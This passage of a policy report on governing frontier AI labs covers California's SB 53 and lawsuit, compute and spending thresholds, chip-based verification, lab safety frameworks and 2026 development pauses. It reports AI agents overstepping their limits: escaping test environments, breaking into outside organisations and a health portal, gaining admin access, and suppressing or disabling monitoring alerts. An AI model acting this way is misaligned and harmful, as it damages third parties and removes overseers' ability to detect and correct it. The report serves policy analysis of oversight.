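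The most directly relevant law was California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). On 22 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request suggests that OpenAI thought the law lacked this duty or stated it unclearly.

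When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on general business law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tests models. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major labs have found. If that is right, it weakens the case against OpenAI in particular and strengthens the case for a rule that covers every lab.

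Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made 27 of these episodes public by the time he sued. Not all of them were attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If a court applied the $2,500 civil penalty the state is seeking to each episode, once for each of the two named companies, the total would be about $400,000. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing records of its agents' actions, so a fine of that size would do little to deter it. But a court could count violations quite differently. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

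OpenAI took much longer to disclose a breach in Australia. On 18 June an unreleased model accessed non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the model was working on a health research task. The portal held aggregate figures and no patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, by emailing a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays and worries within the government too.

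Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to learn more before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called this a mistake and agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the email. Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and is examining whether the breach broke existing law. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways.

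Other labs have had similar problems. Anthropic said in July that Claude models had got out of their test environments and into the systems of three outside organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) traces the misconfigured evaluations back to April, so the public learned of the problem more than three months after it began. The evidence on Google is thinner. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, which seems to conflict with the April date for Anthropic's tests.

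No chip rule applied to any of these incidents. Ordinary hacking laws may apply, but prosecutors would have to apply them to intrusions that no employee seems to have ordered. Reports under SB 53 go to an office in California, which does little to help other governments, such as Australia's.

The two OpenAI cases also show how much the public depends on the labs for information. Hugging Face noticed an intruder in its systems, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learned of its breach because OpenAI reviewed its own records and reported what it found. OpenAI deserves some credit for that. But if disclosure depends on a company's willingness to look, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab that reports no incidents has been careful or has not checked. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, and the inquiry had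 little means of confirming this.

### Models that only the company uses

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model inside the company, often before release or without any release. Labs use their models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. Rules that apply only once a model goes on sale do not cover this use, and neither do export rules if the staff involved are citizens or permanent residents.

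Errors inside a lab can damage the systems meant to catch them. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to the Associated Press, he also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

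Ball and Ramakrishnan, who published their proposal a year before these incidents, explain why a rule about individual models would miss risks of this kind. A lab might use a powerful model to trade on financial markets, and the danger would depend partly on the staff, strategies and other software around it. A lab might also own a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does, and the two could be dangerous together even if each was acceptable alone. Other risks have little to do with models. A lab could fail to screen new employees, leave a valuable algorithm poorly protected, or quietly abolish an internal committee meant to stop reckless decisions.

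SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring developers to assess the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use, and to publish their approach to that risk. It does not set a standard for how isolated a test environment must be.

It also does not limit how fast a lab moves. In September the legislators who wrote the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois asked the leading labs to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent third parties checking compliance. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI is likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They did not see the pact as a replacement for law, but even after writing three binding statutes they had to ask for a voluntary promise on pace.

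### What hardware could reveal about a lab

Chips might still help governments enforce rules on labs, even though export rules do not regulate what labs do. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest that a government could use data from chips to check whether companies in its territory were obeying rules on training. They would collect only a few facts, such as whether a training run had passed a compute threshold, and would leave out the training data.

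The simplest binding rule for developers would rely on data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The data centre's operator would confirm that the notice existed before providing the computing power. The rule would cover only large training runs, so small developers would have nothing to file. The board considers this technically feasible and thinks a licensing system could be built on it.

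The scheme works best when the developer rents its chips. If a lab owns the data centre, it checks its own notice, so a government would need inspectors or an outside auditor. A developer could also rent capacity in a country that had not joined the scheme.

A more ambitious method is workload attestation. Some chips have a sealed area where code runs without interference from the machine's owner, and the chip can sign a statement about what ran there. In principle, a lab could use this to prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, or that a training run had stayed under a limit, without handing over the model. Nvidia's H100 already has such an area, but current versions do not work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

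In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 such mechanisms. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The table gives the ratings for the mechanisms that matter most for checking a lab in its home country.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
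| Data-centre billing and usage records | Number and type of chips, hours used, power and network traffic | Usable now | Leaves out a lab's own data centres and does not add up use across providers |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job is AI training (95% accuracy in one set of tests) | Usable now if the customer cooperates | Researchers have not systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
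| Physical inspection | Whether a site matches what the company declared | Usable now | Takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who is behind a large job, and its stated purpose | Near term | A customer can split its work between providers |
| Software location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near term | Someone might relay signals to fake a location |
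| Workload attestation | That a given test or training limit was respected | Needs research | Does not yet cover jobs spread over many chips |
| Counters built into chips | Number of operations performed | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |

The methods usable now have some precedent. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting duties on developers running very large training runs and on cloud companies hosting very large clusters. Ansari takes this to show that such reporting is practical to administer. The evidence is limited because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone found out how well it would work against a company determined to hide something.

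Experts disagree much more about the stronger methods. The UN board's estimates for developing hardware that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to a view that it can never be done. A domestic regulator could accept weaker guarantees from the hardware because it can also send inspectors, question employees and fine a company for lying. Bernabei and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is political, not technical. That fits billing records and inspections, but Ansari's ratings show that attestation and chip counters still have serious engineering problems.

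There are also objections on grounds of privacy and commercial secrecy. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 Apple resisted the FBI's demand for help with a terrorism suspect's iPhone. They expect companies to resist monitoring built into chips even if it collects nothing personal. A regulator that held training records might also want to use them for other purposes.

Even perfect chip records would have been of limited use for the problems that emerged in 2026. Testing a model usually takes far less compute than training one, so a threshold for large training runs would generally not cover tests. An attestation could prove that a lab had run a test, but not that the agents had stayed inside the test environment. The UN board lists other verification methods better suited to this problem, including audits by people with access to the company, software logs that are difficult to falsify,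 and protection for employees who report wrongdoing. Like the chip-based methods, these all require a rule that defines what the lab has to do.

### Applying each chip restriction to a lab

Such a rule could apply the restrictions on chips to labs. The results vary a good deal.

To be useful, a **licence** for a lab would have to cover large training runs or high-risk tests. A licence required only for release would have come too late for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were still in testing, and one of the models was never going to be released. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops held in 2023, judged that requiring licences for training was premature because good practice in managing AI risks was immature, agencies lacked expertise, and a heavy burden might lead developers to design systems that fell outside the rule. Toner sat on OpenAI's non-profit board at the time, and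 staff from OpenAI and Microsoft gave the workshops technical help. Government expertise has grown since then, but officials still lack an agreed test of whether a model is safe enough.

Customer checks carry over well to a lab's outside users, but they don't cover the lab's own experiments. In July the agents belonged to OpenAI, so there was no customer to check.

Location checks are of little use for labs, whose addresses are public. Model weights can be copied and taken elsewhere, but a copied file has no clock or circuit that could reveal where it went. A more useful check on a lab would establish which outside systems its models can reach during a test, and whether someone would notice if that changed. The California Attorney General's case includes an episode on 20 September that shows why the second part matters. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the case, OpenAI detected within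 minutes that an agent had escaped during a training run, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

A nationality bar would do the most damage for the least benefit. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. Even if half of those people are citizens or permanent residents, whom the bar would not affect, it could still shut up to 35% of technical staff out of their employer's models, including some of the people who test and secure them. None of the 2026 incidents depended on an employee's nationality. There is a legitimate worry that an insider might steal weights or algorithms for a foreign government, but citizens can do this too. A lab can address the risk by vetting everyone with access and limiting how many people have it.

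Toner and Fist thought security requirements of this sort were closest to ready for regulation, because standards written for other software already cover secure development, insider threats and storage. A duty to protect weights would therefore better address the concern behind the nationality bar, and it would bind a lab even if every employee were American.

A **performance threshold** is the most tempting of the five to copy because it seems to give lawmakers a number as clear as a chip's score.

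### What a compute threshold catches

The usual number is training compute, and a developer can estimate it before a run begins. Take the 100,000 chips in Texas and suppose that each can perform 10^15 operations a second. Running flat out, they would perform 10^20 a second between them. Real training runs fall well short of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose that the cluster achieves 35%, or 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The run would therefore use:

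100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is 2.7 times the 10^26 threshold in both Biden's executive order and SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, and 27 times the 10^25 threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". The cluster would pass the EU threshold on the fourth day and the 10^26 threshold after about 33 days.

Developers have several ways to lower their compute count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the questions a rule would have to settle, including whether compute used to generate artificial training data counts, whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning after release. In this example the developer would have to exclude about 63% of its compute to get below 10^26, which would be difficult to justify. A developer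 close to the threshold could get below it with a few favourable assumptions.

A developer could also split a training run into smaller jobs. Toner and Fist compare this to breaking up bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks have to report them. Ansari cites a calculation that a run the size of the one for BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, could be disguised as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Spotting this would require data centres to share information about their customers.

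The threshold can miss a capable model even if the developer reports everything honestly. Suppose the company in Texas also trains a smaller model with a tenth of the compute, 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The American test, set at 10^26, would not cover it, although the EU's would. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model of this general kind, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Its training compute is not public, but Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper suggesting that it had about 100 billion parameters, a third as many as the larger o1-preview. They warn that the figure may be wrong.

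Giving a model like o1-mini more time to work on a question reliably improves its results on many tasks, and the compute it uses to answer does not count as training compute. A company can therefore make the system more capable by using more compute per answer, without raising its official training compute figure. Developers can also train a large model, keep it private, and use its outputs to teach a smaller one (distillation). A rule that applied only on release would miss the unreleased large model, and might miss the small one because its training took too little compute.

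Lawmakers knew about part of this problem. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) traces how the definition in SB 1047 changed. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2024, which might have included o1-mini. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. These changes made the bill less likely to cover cheap models trained on a lot of compute, but more likely to miss capable models trained on little. The EU's rules are more flexible because the European Commission can classify a model as risky even if it was trained on less than 10^25 FLOP.

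Bullock and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and each step adds error. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that laws built on training compute assumed that progress would come from larger and larger training runs, which only a few rich companies could afford. If progress comes from other methods, regulators lose a convenient way to identify which developers to watch.

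Compute thresholds work reasonably well for deciding who has to notify the government about a training run, but much less well for deciding which models are dangerous.

### Attaching duties to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the rules' scope on the developer rather than the model. Their sample text first defines the covered activity as developing or training advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the stated or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks and reasoning at a level "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". It then applies the $1 billion spending test to that activity. They offer the wording as an illustration, and lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

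The argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is partly practical. Frontier companies change much more slowly than their models do, so legislators would not have to keep revising the test for who is covered. They would also not have to decide which changes make a model new. A rule that requires a safety report for every new model needs that definition, because labs often adjust a model's weights, combine it with others or change the software around it. Under a company-based rule, a lab could report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or using, and report major decisions as they came up.

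In July, a spending test would have changed who was covered, because OpenAI would almost certainly have met it whichever model its agents were running on. The test would not by itself have made the test environment safer, because a trigger only determines who has duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what those duties should be. They mention options ranging from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, and admit that they might disagree with each other about how far to go.

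One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks elsewhere, for example by treating banks under common control as one. With only five to ten American firms involved, an attempt would also be easy to spot. This is a good answer to the worry about corporate restructuring, but someone would still have to decide how much of the cost of a data centre, or of a researcher who works on several products, counts as advanced AI research. A company's plans for the year are even harder to verify.

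The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Like a compute test, a spending test would miss a small lab that found a way to match the leaders at a fraction of the cost, and American regulators would have trouble reaching a foreign lab anyway. Caputo's warning applies here too, because new methods could allow many more companies to reach the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if that happened, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that it would still be necessary because the leading companies would keep creating new risks. They would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

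The high threshold addresses the common complaint that the fixed costs of regulation favour large companies over small ones. A start-up spending $50 million a year would have no duties under the sample text. The drawback is that it would not have to report an accident like the one in July.

Lawmakers can combine the two triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a version in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP, or spending $100 million on the compute for one, would bring the whole company under the rules. O1-mini's size would then not matter, provided that OpenAI had trained at least one model over the line, and the duties could extend to internal use, security and testing. A company that relied entirely on small, efficient models would still not be covered. An alternative test based on the company's spending would cover it if it was large, but a small developer with a dangerous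 specialised model would need a separate rule based on what the model can do.

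## The safety frameworks labs write for themselves

A compute or spending test determines which developers a law covers, but lawmakers still have to decide what those developers must do. Today, the rules for most of the risky work inside a frontier lab come from the lab's own safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous model abilities to safeguards. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar documents.

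### From a threshold to a decision

A safety framework consists mainly of promises to test models for named dangerous abilities and to strengthen protections if a model has one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes what a complete version would contain, adapting practice from aviation, nuclear power and banking. The company would state its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It would also set a measurable warning level for each danger and a matching standard for safeguards, and commit to stop developing or releasing the model if the safeguards fell short. All twelve companies in the study score below 25% on risk tolerance, and they often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

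Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is fairly detailed about who decides whether to develop or release a model. Every three to six months, specialists at the company write a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and how well its protections work, and other staff review the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, hear about the decision afterwards, but both must approve it if it rests largely on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the risk anyway.

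The same two executives propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and it has two danger levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

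### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI took its GPT-6 Astra model through these steps in August and September 2026. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

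On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It cautiously paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, without waiting for a firm answer.

The firm answer came on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying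 computer.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were strong enough against both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate screening software has to catch the rest, about one in twelve. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised that it was being tested, as Bengio and colleagues found models increasingly do.

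OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which the framework requires for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Only a small group of testers got Astra's advanced cyber abilities at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards might wrongly block ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

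OpenAI applied the threshold it had published in advance to its own flagship product, and delayed and restricted the product as a result. The framework's weakness is that OpenAI judged its own safeguards. It wrote the standard, ran most of the tests it reported and decided that it had passed. It promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing, but no outsider had the power to stop the launch.

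### How twelve frameworks score

SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues work, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds and describes dangers, risk analysis covers tolerances and thresholds, risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed every score for consistency. SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

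| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
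| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The absolute scores are very low, but SaferAI chose a deliberately aspirational standard and compared a young field with industries that have had decades to develop their rules. A more useful figure is the 54% that a company would score by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion, which is three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where combining the best practices would score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies score zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic documents in detail a post resembling a chief risk officer. These are ordinary corporate arrangements, so immature science is a poor excuse for leaving them out.

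SaferAI's study scored what companies wrote and did not examine what they did, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. Conversely, xAI promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report. The scores also reflect whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could set its danger threshold far too high and still earn credit for having one. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The top score in the table went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 has since replaced.

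### What the labs have changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a dated list of the changes, which makes them easier to follow than most. The table gives the changes that most affect how strict the two companies' promises are.

| Date | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Allows six months of accumulated improvements between full evaluations, up from three. Signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided now prompt more tests and no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically |
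| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one. Adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Drops the "medium risk" limit on releases. Lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to rivals |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must stop |
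| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. Adds Risk Reports and some outside review |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | States that Anthropic may also consider pausing in cases the policy does not list |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research. Guarantees the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received it |

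ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. The insider change of May 2025 narrowed the ASL-3 standard in the same month that Anthropic first activated it for its models. Anthropic said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. That reasoning is plausible for biological weapons but would be weak for a model whose stolen weights could be used to break into computers.

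#### The pause pledge

The largest change came in version 3.0. Anthropic had originally promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes that promise as covering both development and deployment. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under this version, Anthropic commits to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations.

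If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good. This second commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors lacks strong protections, or if Anthropic doesn't have enough information about what they are doing.

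Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, for example, models pass the quick tests, but longer laboratory trials finish only after stronger models have appeared. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political mood favoured competitiveness. Third, one company could not implement the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

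Uncertain test results do little to justify dropping the pledge, because Anthropic says it put the safeguards in place anyway when cases were unclear. Uncertainty is normally a reason to keep a cautious rule. The argument that a company cannot build some safeguards alone is much better, because a promise to pause until it has them may amount to a promise to stop for good while less careful rivals carry on. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

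*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders think the change broke Anthropic's commitments, and that some now consider lab safety promises worthless. Earlier versions of the policy did warn that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals advanced, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew its promise to pause before that promise had been tested.

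Version 3.0 did add some scrutiny. Risk Reports must state the absolute risk of Anthropic's models even if competitors' models are equally risky, and outside reviewers may publish their disagreements. The reviews are compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Both the compulsory reviews and the delay commitments therefore depend on how "highly capable" is defined.

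In February, a model met that definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, the test required either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly came from automation. The second option is demanding. In Anthropic's example, if progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged, because the trend would then probably continue steadily. The new wording is clearer, but under it Anthropic could rely heavily on AI researchers without triggering these commitments.

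#### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels, and the company had said it would not release a model above "medium" (Fortune, 2025). The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical, and made release depend on whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The old limit might still have allowed Astra's launch, because it applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. But the new wording gives a company more room to decide that its own protections are enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as more focused, with stronger requirements. Fortune found safety experts split, with some praising the clearer categories.

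The Decoder reports that OpenAI may now also adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. The condition is sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it is met. SaferAI found several frameworks that measure risk against competitors and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry, since each company can point to another that has already lowered its own.

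Google DeepMind's framework is the only one to cover all four dangers that SaferAI looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. However, it relies heavily on discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which helps explain its 12% score for governance. Commitments this loose are hard to break or visibly weaken. ARI's charge that all three leading developers have retreated from their commitments or worked around them is therefore easier to check for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose clauses were firmer.

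xAI's case is more concrete. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then it had released Grok 4, whose cyber test results exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

Labs have also accepted delays and extra expense to restrain themselves, mostly after something went wrong. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. The company paused reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned RL run, which restarted on 28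 August. New monitoring software added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not applied to every test and training run in which models used tools.

After the 20 September escape, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site. It has since built a control that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. In September it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back to meet its safety standards.

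On 31 August, a month after disclosing its own models' breaches, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. A drawback of halting the evaluations is that outside testers learn less about the models in the meantime.

On 30 November Anthropic also postponed pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data) for its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. The delay seems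 to rest on the general discretion spelled out in version 3.1, since Anthropic has not tied it to either of the listed situations. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

The public has to take most of this on trust:

- **OpenAI's August pause** is known from OpenAI's own posts, which name no outside body that checked it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the details to the company.
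- **OpenAI's 11-day halt in September** also rests on the company's account, which IT Home passed on.
- **The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra** has somewhat better support, since the Wall Street Journal reported it before OpenAI publicly confirmed it. Anyone could also see that no such model went on sale in October.
- **Anthropic's halt and its pretraining delay** come from Anthropic's statements and Amodei's essay.

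Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a lab has stopped a training run, whereas customers can see when it withholds a product. The billing and usage records that Ansari rates as usable now might show whether a large run had stopped, at least if the lab rented its chips from another company.

The pauses may be real even though there are doubts about verifying them. OpenAI had strong reasons to stop in July, since its systems had just attacked another company and needed repair anyway. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint for its own sake, if Amodei's account is right. But the longest of these pauses lasted weeks, and each company decided when its own pause began and ended.

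### Why each lab prefers speed

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is a version of the race argument, in which competition pushes labs to hurry even if they would all prefer a slower pace. The table illustrates this with two labs that each choose to be careful or fast. Each cell gives Lab A's payoff, then Lab B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for the basic argument.

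| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Lab A is fast** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

Suppose that if Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 5 by being careful and 7 by being fast, perhaps because a better model wins it customers. If Lab B is fast, Lab A gets 2 by being careful and 3 by being fast. Lab A therefore does better by being fast whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. Both end up with 3, although both would have had 5 if they had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither lab is reckless or ignorant of the risk.

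Labs meet more than once, though, and repetition can change the answer. Suppose both labs start out careful, and each will stay careful until the other speeds up, after which it will be fast for good. Let d be the weight a lab gives to the next round relative to this one, between 0 and 1. Staying careful earns 5 in every round, worth 5/(1 − d) in total. Speeding up earns 7 once and 3 ever after, worth 7 + 3d/(1 − d). Care pays at least as well when:

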